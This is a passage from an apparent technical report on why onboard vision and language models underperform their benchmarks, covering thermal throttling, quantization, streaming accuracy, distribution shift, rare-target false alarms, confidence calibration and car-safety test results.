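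A program can also run more slowly when it uses more threads. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Inference performance evaluation for LLMs on edge devices*, measured how fast a Xiaomi phone's CPU multiplied matrices, the main work of a language model. Using eight threads instead of four cut the speed from 68 to 21 billion calculations per second. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to limited memory bandwidth and poorly divided work. Half the phone's eight cores are slow, energy-saving ones, so the fast cores may also have been waiting for them to finish.

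### Heat

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. When the chip reaches its temperature limit, it lowers its clock speed to use less power, which is called thermal throttling. The temperature it settles at is roughly

temperature of the surroundings + watts × thermal resistance,

where thermal resistance is the number of degrees the chip warms per watt. Suppose a board draws 15 watts, warms by 4 °C per watt and has a limit of 95 °C. In a laboratory at 20 °C it settles at 80 °C and never throttles. In a sealed box at 45 °C it would reach 105 °C, so it has to cut its power to 12.5 watts. If the chip can lower its voltage along with its clock speed, it may need to slow down by only about 6%. If the voltage is already at its minimum, it has to slow down by about 17%, and a detector that took 30 milliseconds per picture now takes 36. At 30 pictures a second, it can no longer keep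 up.

A board takes time to warm up, so a short demonstration can end before throttling starts. Swami's monitoring recorded no throttling, but each GPU trial had only 500 pictures, which would take about five seconds to process if they ran back to back. The trials therefore provide little evidence about whether a board would throttle during an hour-long flight in the sun.

Language models can keep a phone's processor busy for much longer. On the phone Chen and colleagues tested, a 4-bit LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters took 80 seconds to produce its first token on the GPU, then generated about 6 tokens per second. A 200-token reply would therefore take nearly two minutes. A developer should time the tenth reply in a row as well as the first, with the device in its finished casing and at the highest temperature it is meant to withstand.

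### Processors that don't suit the model

Developers often quantize a model to make it faster, but Shin found that this depends on the processor. The same ResNet-50 classifier ran on four CPUs:

| CPU | FP32 (ms) | INT8 (ms) | Effect of INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson AGX Orin | 38.5 | 18.2 | 2.1 times faster |
| Raspberry Pi 5 | 145.0 | 79.1 | 1.8 times faster |
| NXP i.MX8M Nano | 680.2 | 1,123.0 | 1.7 times slower |
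| Intel Core i9 | 9.3 | 16.3 | 1.8 times slower |

The two CPUs that ran the model faster after quantization have an instruction that multiplies several pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds up the products in one step. The other two have to convert the numbers to a wider format first, which takes more time than quantization saves. A developer who tried quantization only on the Intel desktop would wrongly conclude that it also slows the model down on the Jetson. Most of Shin's timings are medians or single runs, so they don't show how slow the slowest runs can be, but these differences are far too large to be chance.

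Models also slow down when an accelerator can't handle some of their operations and passes them to another processor. DEEPX's compiler kept DETR's accuracy intact by leaving most of its transformer on the host CPU. In Shin's timings, the NPU took 41 milliseconds per picture and the CPU took 911, and data transfers brought the total to about a second. A car at 100 km/h travels 28 meters in that time.

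Shin split DETR between the GPU and a second built-in accelerator on a Jetson board. Processing each picture took 399 milliseconds, compared with 13 on the GPU alone. One cause was that the accelerator supported only some of the model's layers, so processing had to keep switching between the two. Another was that the model ran in 16-bit floating point, in which the accelerator is about 14 times slower than in INT8.

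The software doesn't always report such a switch. In one of Shin's set-ups, the runtime listed its GPU software as available but ran the model on the CPU, because it couldn't find one library file. Each picture took 11.83 milliseconds instead of 0.41. The answers would have been right, so only a timing test could have exposed the mistake.

Choosing the fastest processor is also risky because it can make the model less accurate. When Chen and colleagues moved the 4-bit LLaMA model from the phone's CPU to its GPU, speed rose from 4.0 to 5.8 tokens per second, but perplexity rose from 4.5 to 54. The same thing happened on a small Rockchip board but not on an Apple laptop, so the fault probably lies in the GPU software that the phone and the board shared. Developers therefore have to measure speed and accuracy on the same build.

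### Moving the answer off the chip

Shin's most surprising timing result is that the size of a model's output can limit speed. On the DEEPX chip, the small detector YOLOv5s needed 2.6 milliseconds of computing time per picture, slightly less than ResNet-50's 2.8. Yet the chip processed only 41 pictures a second with YOLOv5s, 26 times fewer than with ResNet-50.

A classifier such as ResNet-50 returns one number per category, about 4 kilobytes in all. YOLOv5s returned 5.5 megabytes of unfiltered results, which had to travel to the host computer over a low-bandwidth link. Because of this bottleneck, using all three of the chip's cores instead of one barely sped up YOLOv5s, while it made ResNet-50 2.2 times faster. On a single core, the speed gap between the two models would therefore have been about 12-fold.

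To check that output size was the cause, Shin built artificial models with the same computing time, 2.7 milliseconds, and outputs from 4 kilobytes to 4 megabytes. Three cores tripled the throughput as long as the output stayed below about 63 kilobytes. At 2 megabytes, the extra cores made no difference. All the cores share one link, so with N cores it becomes the bottleneck when

transfer time > computing time ÷ N.

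Here the threshold was roughly 320 kilobytes, and a faster link would raise it. Transfer time can also grow faster than output size. Doubling the output from 1 to 2 megabytes raised the transfer time from 2.4 to 8.9 milliseconds. A developer can avoid much of this delay by filtering the results on the chip, if it supports the necessary operations, and sending only the final boxes.

### Scoring a model against the present

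In an ordinary benchmark, the model receives the next picture only after it has finished with the last one. *VSAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that respond to live video, points out that this gives larger models unlimited processing time. Li and colleagues proposed streaming accuracy, a score that penalizes delay. At each moment tᵢ when a new picture arrives, this score compares the latest answer the model finished before tᵢ with the true scene at tᵢ. It then applies the usual measure, such as mAP, to all these pairs.

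A detector can lose points under this rule even if it analyzed its picture perfectly. When a box moves sideways by a fraction d of its width, the old and new boxes overlap by

(1 − d) / (1 + d).

When a box is off by a third of its width (d = 1/3), the overlap is 0.5, a common minimum for counting a box as correct. A pedestrian half a meter wide who walks across the view of a stationary camera at 1.4 meters per second moves a third of that width in 0.12 seconds. Each answer also stays in use until the next one is ready, so if a detector takes 0.7 seconds per picture, its latest answer shows where things were between 0.7 and 1.4 seconds ago.

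Li and colleagues tested detectors on 24 driving videos, using a desktop GPU. HTC, an accurate detector that took 0.7 seconds per picture, scored an mAP of 38.0 out of 100 in the ordinary test but 6.2 in the streaming test. A fast detector that finished within the 33 milliseconds between pictures did no better, at 6.0, because it had to use pictures shrunk to a fifth of their height and width. The best single detector was Mask R-CNN, using half-size pictures, which scored 12.0 even though it took 57 milliseconds per picture and would have been excluded by the common rule that a detector must keep pace with the camera.

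Waiting for a new picture can also help. Suppose a detector takes 50 milliseconds to process a picture and a new one arrives every 33. When it finishes the first picture, the newest one is already 17 milliseconds old. If it waits another 17 milliseconds for a fresh picture, its next answer comes 17 milliseconds later but is based on a picture taken 33 milliseconds later. Timing the detector's work this way raised Mask R-CNN's score from 12.0 to 13.0. When Li and colleagues simulated unlimited GPUs, the best score was 14.4. Extra GPUs let work on the next picture start sooner, though each picture still takes as long to process.

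### When delay reverses a ranking

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving*, list streaming scores for detectors that locate objects around a car from six cameras. Two of them change places when the computer changes:

| Detector | RTX 3090: pictures per second | RTX 3090: streaming mAP | GTX 1060: pictures per second | GTX 1060: streaming mAP |
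|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | 2.4 | 31.0 | 0.3 | 7.4 |
| BEVDet | 12.6 | 28.9 | 3.3 | 25.4 |

On the faster desktop card, BEVFormer's better analysis outweighs its delay. On the slower card, its answers are more than three seconds old, and BEVDet scores over three times as high. A buyer who compared them only on the faster card would pick the wrong one for the slower card. Wang and colleagues also found that the ranking of such detectors changes with available computing power. Buyers could realistically face this choice, since *MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a benchmark for car computers that measures latency against a deadline, includes BEVFormer.

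A third detector, StreamPETR, was faster and more accurate than both on each card, so slower hardware does not always reverse a ranking. Its score fell from 39.1 on the RTX 3090 to 36.8 on the GTX 1060 and 29.9 on a Jetson AGX Orin. The Jetson's published computing power is slightly higher than the GTX 1060's, but it processed only 2.1 pictures a second compared with 6.4. Published chip figures are therefore a poor substitute for timing the model on the device.

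### Predicting ahead

A system can make up for some of the delay by estimating where each object will be when the answer arrives. Li and colleagues did this by tracking the boxes and assuming they kept moving at the same speed, which raised the streaming score from 13.0 to 16.7. A slower but more accurate setting then became worthwhile and raised the score to 17.8.

On the Jetson, Peng and colleagues compared this approach with speeding up the model. Their detector scored 30.4 when it repeated its last answer. Moving each object forward at constant speed raised the score to 33.1, about as much as nearly doubling the number of pictures per second (33.4). A small network that also predicts curved paths scored 35.3, about 80% of the detector's score without delay. But prediction can't account for an object the detector hasn't found yet. If a child steps out from behind a parked car after the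 camera has taken the picture, the system can't react until it has processed a later picture.

Streaming accuracy is also an average, so it doesn't replace measuring tail latency. In Li and colleagues' tests, processing times varied by up to 11% around their average, but streaming scores varied by only about 0.5% between runs. A detector that froze for one second every ten minutes would lose almost no streaming accuracy, even though a car at 100 km/h would travel 28 meters during each freeze.

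## Operating conditions missing from the test data

A drone can fail over snow if every test picture showed grass, even if it carries the same model as in the demonstration, its chip computes the same outputs fast enough, and its camera is clean. The last premise in inferring field performance from a test is that field conditions resemble test conditions. Engineers call a difference between the two a distribution shift.

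### What can change

A test set is a sample of pictures x with right answers y. The chance of drawing a particular pair is

p(x, y) = p(y) × p(x | y),

where p(y) is how often that kind of object appears and p(x | y) describes what pictures of it look like. Either can change between the test and the field.

Weather, dust, glare and darkness change how objects look. Fog, for example, scatters light, so the contrast between an object and its background shrinks with distance. The fraction of contrast left at distance d is about e^(−3d/V), where the visibility V is the distance at which 5% is left. If the visibility is 100 meters, a dark car keeps 47% of its contrast at 25 meters and 22% at 50 meters.

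A model can learn to recognize faint outlines if its training pictures contain them. In *WebSerial Vision Training for Microcontrollers*, a classifier with about 20,600 parameters recognized a cup in a nearly dark room with 95% confidence after training on pictures taken in similar darkness. But if the sun drives part of a camera's sensor to its maximum reading, an object there leaves no trace in the picture, so no amount of training can help the model detect it.

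The same experiment measured both bench and live scores for one small device. Averaged over five runs, the classifier scored 95.6% on pictures held back from training. On the live camera it scored 98% for cups, 87% for an empty scene and 83% for pens. Each run held back only nine pictures, so one mistake lowered that run's score by 11 points, and the difference between 95.6% and the live average of 89% could be luck. The low score for pens is probably not luck, because it was close to 83% in every run.

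A new viewpoint also changes an object's appearance. Seen from 10 degrees above the horizon, a truck 3 meters high shows almost its whole side. From 80 degrees, the side appears only half a meter high, and the roof fills most of the outline. A model that learned to recognize trucks by their wheels and windows can then see little of the features it relies on.

The field can also contain objects that the model has no category for. COCO's 80 categories include horses, cows and sheep but not deer. A detector trained on COCO may label a deer as a horse or ignore it. Training encourages it to ignore deer, because any deer in a training picture has no bounding box and so counts as background.

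Some of these changes are gradual. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, lists slow changes to landscapes in satellite pictures, dirt building up on sensors, and updates to a sensor's software. A system that passed its test in spring can be operating outside the tested conditions by winter, even if it has stayed in the same place.

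Deception differs from all of these conditions because an adversary chooses the change. Suppose 1 in 1,000 paint patterns makes a detector miss a vehicle. If vehicles were painted at random, the detector would miss 0.1% of them. An adversary who finds such a pattern can paint it on every vehicle, and the detector will then miss them all. Onboard AI can make the search easier, since anyone who captures a drone may also get its model and can test patterns on it.

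Adversaries can also plant pictures in the training data that make the model malfunction only when a particular trigger appears, so it scores normally on ordinary test pictures. The National Academies consider testing for every possible trigger intractable, and recommend protecting the training data and monitoring the system's performance while it runs.

### When targets are rare

A change in how often targets appear can make a good detector nearly useless, even if every image looks like those in the test. Suppose a detector finds 95% of targets and raises a false alarm on 1% of the images that contain none. The table shows its results on 100,000 images.

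| | Half the images hold a target | One image in 1,000 holds a target |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a target | 50,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 47,500 | 95 |
| False alarms | 500 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 99% | 9% |

In general, if the detector finds a share h of the targets, raises false alarms on a share f of the other images, and a share p of all images hold a target, then

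share of alarms that are correct = hp / (hp + f(1 − p)).

The detector's own error rates, h and f, are the same in both columns. Only p has changed.

Benchmarks tend to hide false alarms on empty scenes because their makers collect pictures that contain objects. Nearly every picture in COCO contains at least one object from its categories, whereas a surveillance drone can fly for an hour over empty fields. At 30 pictures a second, false alarms in 1% of pictures would mean 18 a minute, although many would repeat the same mistake in successive frames.

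Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. With one target in 1,000 images, this detector is right on 99.0% of the images, while a detector that never raised an alarm would be right on 99.9%.

At this frequency, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 1,050 for half the alarms to be correct, and to about 1 in 104,000 for 99% to be correct. If a detector raises no false alarms on n independent target-free images, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is about 3/n, so demonstrating the lower rate takes more than 300,000 such images without a false alarm. Raising the confidence threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector also misses more targets.

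Whether 9% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. An analyst would have to check about 12 alarms for every target found, which may be much faster than looking through all the images. The same rate would be disastrous for a weapon that fires on each alarm, because most of the alarms are false.

### A change of angle

In a US Air Force trial described in 2021, an experimental target-recognition program failed outside its training conditions. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Major General Daniel Simpson said the program had done well with data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence in its answers was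 90%. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

This is weak evidence for the size of the loss because it rests on one officer's remarks. They include neither the number of pictures nor a score for the favorable conditions, so the gap can't be calculated. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed at the same time, so the angle may not fully explain the loss. Nothing in the remarks indicates that the program ran onboard. The type of missile is also uncertain, because the first account describes surface-to-surface missiles and HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* describes surface-to-air ones.

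The explanation for the failure is still plausible. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, attributes such brittleness to training data with too many pictures from one vantage point and too few from others. Carmakers can go out and photograph more pedestrians, but the Air Force can't easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every side. Developers increasingly fill the gap with artificial pictures, which help only if they include the changes that will occur in the field.

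ObjectNet, published in 2019 by Andrei Barbu and colleagues at MIT, is a more careful test of viewpoint. They asked people to photograph household objects at home and specified the room, the object's rotation and the camera angle, so a chair might lie on its side in a bathroom. Image classifiers trained on ImageNet, where chairs mostly stand upright, scored 40–45 points lower on ObjectNet, which is the drop that Miller and Lohn cite.

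That drop is no longer typical of the best models. In 2021 OpenAI compared a standard ImageNet classifier, ResNet-101, with CLIP, a model it had trained on 400 million pictures and captions from the internet. Both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, but on ObjectNet ResNet-101 scored 32.6% and CLIP 72.3%. By 2023 a Google model with 22 billion parameters had reached 87.6% on ObjectNet.

These results are only partly reassuring for buyers of onboard systems. Google's model would need about 44 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter, and the Orin Nano has 8. CLIP's image-processing part has about 300 million parameters and would fit, though it may be too slow for some jobs. The comparison suggests that varied training pictures matter a great deal, so a compact classifier trained on ImageNet alone could still lose as much accuracy as ResNet-101 did.

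### Emergency braking in rain and darkness

Automatic emergency braking is one of the few onboard systems that independent testers have tried outside the usual test conditions. It detects obstacles with cameras, radar or both, and brakes if the driver doesn't react.

AAA, the American motoring organization, tested four 2020 models on a closed course in simulated rain. In dry, ideal conditions, none of them hit a stopped car (RK Motors, *Driver-assistance technology can fail in rain, leading to crashes in AAA study*). In the rain, they hit the car in 17% of runs at 25 mph (FenderBender, *ADAS features can struggle to 'see' in bad weather*) and in 33% at 35 mph. Cars with lane-keeping assistance left their lane in 69% of runs (AAA, *Rained Out*).

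Jalopnik's *No, Your Driver Aids Won't Work In Storms* points out that the simulated rain fell only in front of the cars' sensors and the pavement stayed dry. Longer braking distances on a wet road therefore can't explain the collisions, and the cars probably failed to detect the stopped car in time. A wet road would probably lead to more collisions. Late detection is worse at higher speeds because braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs almost twice the distance to brake to a stop from 35 mph as from 25.

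Darkness and clothing can matter even more. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, drove three 2023 vehicle models at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy crossing a dark track. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed for each outfit and level of street lighting, for which US federal guidance recommends 20 lux. The table covers runs with low beams.

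| Clothing | Honda CR-V: unlit / 10 lux / 20 lux | Mazda CX-5: unlit / 10 lux / 20 lux |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% / 9% / 39% | 30% / 31% / 84% |
| White | 0% / 95% / 62% | 38% / 33% / 32% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% / 0% / 0% | 53% / 58% / 62% |
| Reflective strips on limbs | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% / 0% |

The CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of all runs and the CX-5 in 88%. The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped in time in every run but one, so the task was possible for a car on sale at the time.

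Reflective strips, which help human drivers recognize a moving person, made the other two systems fail completely. IIHS doesn't know why, though its researcher thinks the moving strips probably confused the sensors. More light didn't reliably help. The CR-V slowed more for white clothing at 10 lux than at 20, so testing only the darkest and brightest conditions would have missed its best result.

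The CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's earlier nighttime test. That test used dummies in black shirts and blue pants, so the rating gave little indication of how the car would respond to a road worker in reflective clothing. According to IIHS, pedestrian braking systems reduce real-world pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but have a negligible effect on dark roads. The overall figure therefore overstates how much the systems help at night, when most fatal pedestrian crashes happen.

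Carmakers have since been working on nighttime performance, partly because the institute's newer ratings emphasize it. Commercial vehicles seem to be behind. Marginal and poor results were common in the first such ratings for cargo vans and heavy pickups, but at least one vehicle did well in each test (IIHS, 2026).

### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

Track tests cover only the conditions that testers thought to try. The US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating how Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" performed on public roads in glare, fog and dust. Despite its name, it is a driver-assistance system, and the driver must be ready to take over. It relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

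The investigation began in October 2024 with four reported crashes. By March 2026 it covered nine, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it gave no alert until immediately before impact. In Tesla's responses, the agency found more crashes in which the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

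Tesla began work on an update to the warning software on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla has also announced a "direct photon-counting" technique, which it said eliminates performance loss in glare.

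That month NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the more detailed stage. It covers about 3.2 million vehicles and will also examine six more recent incidents. In July the agency sent Tesla questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by August 12. The investigation still appeared to be open in mid-October, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described it in the present tense. The agency has raised concerns about the system but has not announced a finding that it is defective.

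Nine crashes among millions of vehicles aren't enough to calculate a failure rate. The true number may be higher, since Tesla told the agency that it couldn't identify all such crashes uniformly because of limits in its data and labeling. A rate also requires the distance driven in fog or glare. In the July letter, the agency asks for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but those figures wouldn't show how many of the miles were driven in poor visibility.

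The letter asks for the measurements that would test the premise directly: the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and the number of training and test examples that contain fog, glare or airborne dust. It also asks Tesla to comment on its public statements, including Elon Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", which he made in reply to a post about the system struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

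NHTSA is also asking about false alarms. Poor visibility is rare compared with normal driving, so even a small false-alarm rate could produce more false warnings than true ones, as with the rare targets above. Drivers dislike needless warnings and braking, which gives a carmaker a reason to make the software less sensitive, but less sensitive software can miss real fog. NHTSA wants to know what changes Tesla made to reduce false detections and how many more real detections were missed as a result. It also asks why a 2024 update changed one visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its chime.

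### Why confidence gives little warning

If a model's confidence score were low in unfamiliar conditions, the system could hand over to a person or slow down. But the Air Force program's confidence was still 90% even though it was wrong about three-quarters of the time.

The usual formula for confidence partly explains this. A classifier gives each category a raw score z and converts the scores into percentages:

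confidence in category i = e^(zᵢ) / (sum of e^(z) over all categories).

If the scores for truck, car and bus are 5, 2 and 1, the confidence in "truck" is 94%. For an unfamiliar object that matches none of them well, the scores might be −1, −4 and −5. The confidence in "truck" is again 94%, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores. The three percentages must add up to 100 because there is no "none of these" option.

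Many detectors score each category separately, so they can give every category a low confidence score. But developers train these detectors only on the objects and backgrounds in the data they have collected, and this training doesn't guarantee low scores for anything else. According to the National Academies, AI models can't reliably detect when an input differs from their training data.

Training also pushes confidence up. The penalty for a picture is usually −log(confidence in the right category), which keeps falling as confidence approaches 100%, even after the model has the answer right. Developers can correct for this by dividing all the raw scores by a number T, chosen so that about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right. With T = 2, the 94% above becomes 74%. But T is only right for pictures like the sample they used to choose it. In fog, accuracy can fall much faster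 than confidence.

A change in how often targets appear has the same effect, even if the images look the same as before. Suppose a detector's confidence is correct when half the images contain a target, so that 90% confidence means odds of 9 to 1 in favor of a target. If only one image in 1,000 contains a target, the odds before detection fall from 1 to 1 to 1 to 999. The same 90% confidence then means odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. The operator can easily correct this error if they know how rare targets are, but in a new place they may not.

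One remedy is to train several models separately and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues at Google found in 2019 that this gave more reliable uncertainty estimates under shift than adjusting a single model with T, although the estimates still got worse as the shift grew. Running five models takes about five times as much computing power as running one, which a small drone may not have. The other approach is to build a separate detector for bad conditions, as Tesla did, but that detector needs its own examples of fog and glare and can fail in the same way as the main model.

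### Whether rankings survive

A benchmark may still identify the best model even when it overstates how good that model is. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test, the models' ranking hardly changed, and each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one.

With B for a model's benchmark score and U for its performance in use, as before, such a relation is roughly a straight line:

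U = aB + b.

The loss between bench and field is then

B − U = (1 − a)B − b.

If a model's field score equals a times its benchmark score plus b, with a = 1.1 and b = −20 points, a model that scores 75 on the benchmark scores 62.5 in the field, and one that scores 85 scores 73.5. Both lose more than 11 points, but the better model stays ahead and loses slightly less. A buyer could test a few models in the field, estimate a and b, and use the line to predict how others would score. Without those field tests, the buyer doesn't know b and can't tell from the benchmark whether even the best model is good enough.

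John Miller, Rohan Taori and colleagues looked for such lines more widely in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). After rescaling the scores, they found close linear relations for several variants of ImageNet and for satellite and wildlife pictures. The relations held across model designs, training set sizes and lengths of training. This is the strongest argument for taking benchmarks seriously, and it implies that small onboard models, which have a lower B, will probably have a lower U as well.

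The same study found exceptions. For tissue slides from a hospital that had not supplied the training data, and for some kinds of artificial noise, a model's score in familiar conditions predicted its score in the new ones much less well. This relationship can also break down when models learn from different data. ResNet-101 and CLIP had the same score on ImageNet but were 40 points apart on ObjectNet.

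A line also doesn't help much in choosing between models with similar scores. Results scatter around it, and the candidates for one small chip may be only a point or two apart on the benchmark, so they can easily rank differently in the field.

In the braking tests, the car that slowed more depended on the conditions. For a pedestrian in white under 10 lux of street lighting, the CR-V slowed by 95% and the CX-5 by 33%. For a pedestrian in a reflective jacket, the CX-5 slowed by 58% and the CR-V didn't slow at all. Ranking these two cars by a single score for "pedestrian detection at night" would therefore be wrong for at least one of the pedestrians.

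The ranking of two detectors can also reverse when targets become rarer. The detector above finds 95% of targets with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Suppose a second detector finds 80% with a rate of 0.01%. On a test set where half the images hold targets, the first classifies 97% of images correctly and the second 90%. When one image in 1,000 holds a target, 9% of the first detector's alarms are correct, compared with 89% of the second's. The first still finds more targets, so it may be better for an analyst who can check every alarm, but the second is better if each alarm sends out a patrol.

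## How the losses combine and how to measure each one

Adding up losses that were measured separately can give the wrong total, because one cause can change how much damage another does. Suppose a smaller model lowers mAP by 15 points, 8-bit integers lower it by 3 and camera noise lowers it by 15. The sum is 33 points, but the real drop from the demonstration to the deployed system could be much larger or smaller.

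### Size, precision and noise in one detector

Those three figures come from an experiment in which the combined loss was 42 points. Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025), in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, ran five sizes of the detector YOLO12 at several levels of precision on the original COCO images and on copies they had degraded with software. Their "medium noise" changed each pixel's value by a random amount with a standard deviation of 35 to 55, on a scale from 0 to 255.

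| Model | mAP, clean | mAP, medium noise | Lost to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest, FP32 | 0.551 | 0.401 | 27% |
| Largest, INT8 | 0.520 | 0.340 | 35% |
| Smallest, FP32 | 0.405 | 0.165 | 59% |
| Smallest, INT8 | 0.333 | 0.131 | 61% |

(The noisy scores follow from the clean scores and the percentage losses in the paper.)

The largest FP32 model scores 0.551. Switching to the smallest size alone lowers the score by 0.147, switching to INT8 alone by 0.031, and adding noise alone by 0.150. Subtracting all three losses predicts a score of about 0.22, but the smallest INT8 model scores only 0.131 in noise. Multiplying the percentages of the score that remain after each change (73%, 94% and 73%) gives a worse prediction of 0.28.

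Most of the error comes from model size and noise. Noise lowers the largest FP32 model's score by 0.150 and the smallest's by 0.240, even though the smallest starts with a lower score. Karimov and colleagues did not test why. One possible reason is that a weaker model has smaller margins between its top two predictions, which was also the suggested reason why bit flips did more harm to a less accurate network. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of mismatches between training and deployment software, reports that larger models within a family also tended to lose less accuracy.

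Model size doesn't interact with every kind of damage. The smallest FP32 model lost 13% under medium blur and the largest lost 12%, so multiplying percentages would have worked well for blur. Averaging across types of damage can hide this difference. When Karimov and colleagues damaged a random half of the pictures in assorted ways, the smallest model lost only 8%, because blur, low contrast and compression diluted the effect of noise.

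Losses can also overlap, making the combined loss smaller than their sum. On the smallest model, INT8 lowers the score by 0.072 with clean pictures and 0.034 with noisy ones, presumably because noise already hides some of the objects that rounding would have made the model miss. The overlap was stronger in Shin's tests of the detector DETR, where quantizing both halves of the model lowered the score no more than quantizing the transformer half alone.

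The YOLO12 figures don't predict the loss on any particular drone, because the noise was synthetic and all the runs were on a desktop GPU. Noise from a real sensor has a different pattern, and the camera's image signal processor removes some of it before the picture reaches the model.

### Why the order of the changes matters

Because the losses interact, the share attributed to each cause depends on the order in which a developer introduces the causes. The next table shows two orders that both take the same detector from 0.551 to 0.131.

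| Change | Loss with noise added last | Loss with noise added first |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.147 | 0.237 |
| INT8 | 0.072 | 0.034 |
| Noise | 0.202 | 0.150 |
| Total | 0.420 | 0.420 |

Both columns are correct, but the left one attributes more of the loss to the camera and the right one attributes more to the model. A vendor or a camera maker could therefore quote whichever column favors it.

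Starting from the finished system and undoing one change at a time is more useful for deciding what to fix. On noisy pictures, the smallest INT8 model scores 0.131. Returning to FP32 would add 0.034, removing the noise would add 0.202, and using the largest model size would add 0.209. A developer who tested only on clean pictures would expect FP32 to add twice as much as it does on noisy ones.

This developer could have avoided the loss from INT8 by using 16-bit floating point (FP16). On the desktop GPU, FP16 kept the score within 0.001 of FP32 at every size and was slightly faster than INT8. The smallest model took 2.2 milliseconds per picture in FP16 and 2.6 in INT8. Some NPUs don't support FP16, or run it much more slowly.

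### Whether quantization makes a model more fragile

Researchers disagree about whether poor pictures reduce a quantized model's accuracy more than the original's. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) argue that they do, and that tests on clean pictures miss the problem. They reduced the parameters of DeiT-S, a small transformer that classifies pictures, to 4 bits each. Its accuracy fell from 79.9% to 78.9% on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but from 39.5% to 33.8% on pictures with severely altered contrast. Under three kinds of severe noise, it fell by about 4 points.

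Karimov and colleagues found that INT8 models were more sensitive to noise than their FP32 versions, but only the largest was also more sensitive to blur. Under medium noise, every INT8 model lost a larger share of its score than its FP32 version did, by 0.3 to 7.5 percentage points. Under medium blur, the four smaller sizes lost 11–13% at either precision, while the largest lost 15% in INT8 and 12% in FP32.

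In the broadest test, lower numerical precision did not consistently make models more or less sensitive to image damage. *CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026) ran 26 crowd-counting models on four datasets under 23 kinds of damage, ranging from rain to video compression. It compared FP32, FP16 and INT8 by how much the damage raised each model's counting error, as a percentage of its error on clean pictures. FP16 made almost no difference. INT8 reduced the percentage in 60 of the 104 combinations of model and dataset and raised it in 44, a split that chance could easily produce.

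This way of scoring may explain part of the disagreement. The crowd counter GCHF had an average error of 7.1 people on clean pictures from one dataset and 14.2 on damaged ones, an increase of 100%. In INT8 the errors were 8.3 and 14.6, an increase of 77%. By this measure quantization made the model more robust, even though the INT8 version had larger errors on both sets of pictures. A developer should therefore look at the error in bad conditions as well as the percentage increase.

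The scoring doesn't explain the Recti-Q result, however. Measured relative to its own clean score, DeiT-S lost 51% of its accuracy to the contrast change in full precision and 57% with 4-bit parameters. Other differences between the studies are more likely causes:

- Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues chose 4-bit parameters, which have only 16 possible values, as a stress test.
- They quantized without calibration data. Hasan and Peng tuned the clipping limit for each INT8 model and left some sensitive operations at higher precision.
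- Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues report the worst cases at the highest severity, while the count of 60 and 44 averages over mild and severe damage of every kind.
- DeiT-S is a transformer, and most of the crowd counters are convolutional.

Nobody has varied these one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. Recti-Q includes a convolutional model, ResNet-50, whose accuracy under noise barely changed after quantization. But its file shrank only from 97.8 to 91.0 megabytes, compared with 84.2 to 26.2 for DeiT-S, so most of the model probably stayed in full precision.

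The CrowdCC and YOLO12 results are also closer than their headline findings suggest. In CrowdCC, the median effect of INT8 was to make models slightly more sensitive to random noise and slightly less sensitive to blur, roughly as in the YOLO12 results. But the effect varied widely between models. INT8 raised the percentage increase in error under noise by more than 20 percentage points for a tenth of the combinations, and lowered it by more than 13 for another tenth. A developer can't predict the effect on one model from results for others, so they have to test the quantized model on the kinds of bad pictures it will receive.

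Quantization can also change which model is best. On one crowd dataset, a model called PET had the lowest error on clean images. Across all the damaged images, STEERER-HRNet had the lowest average error in FP32, but PET had the lowest in INT8.

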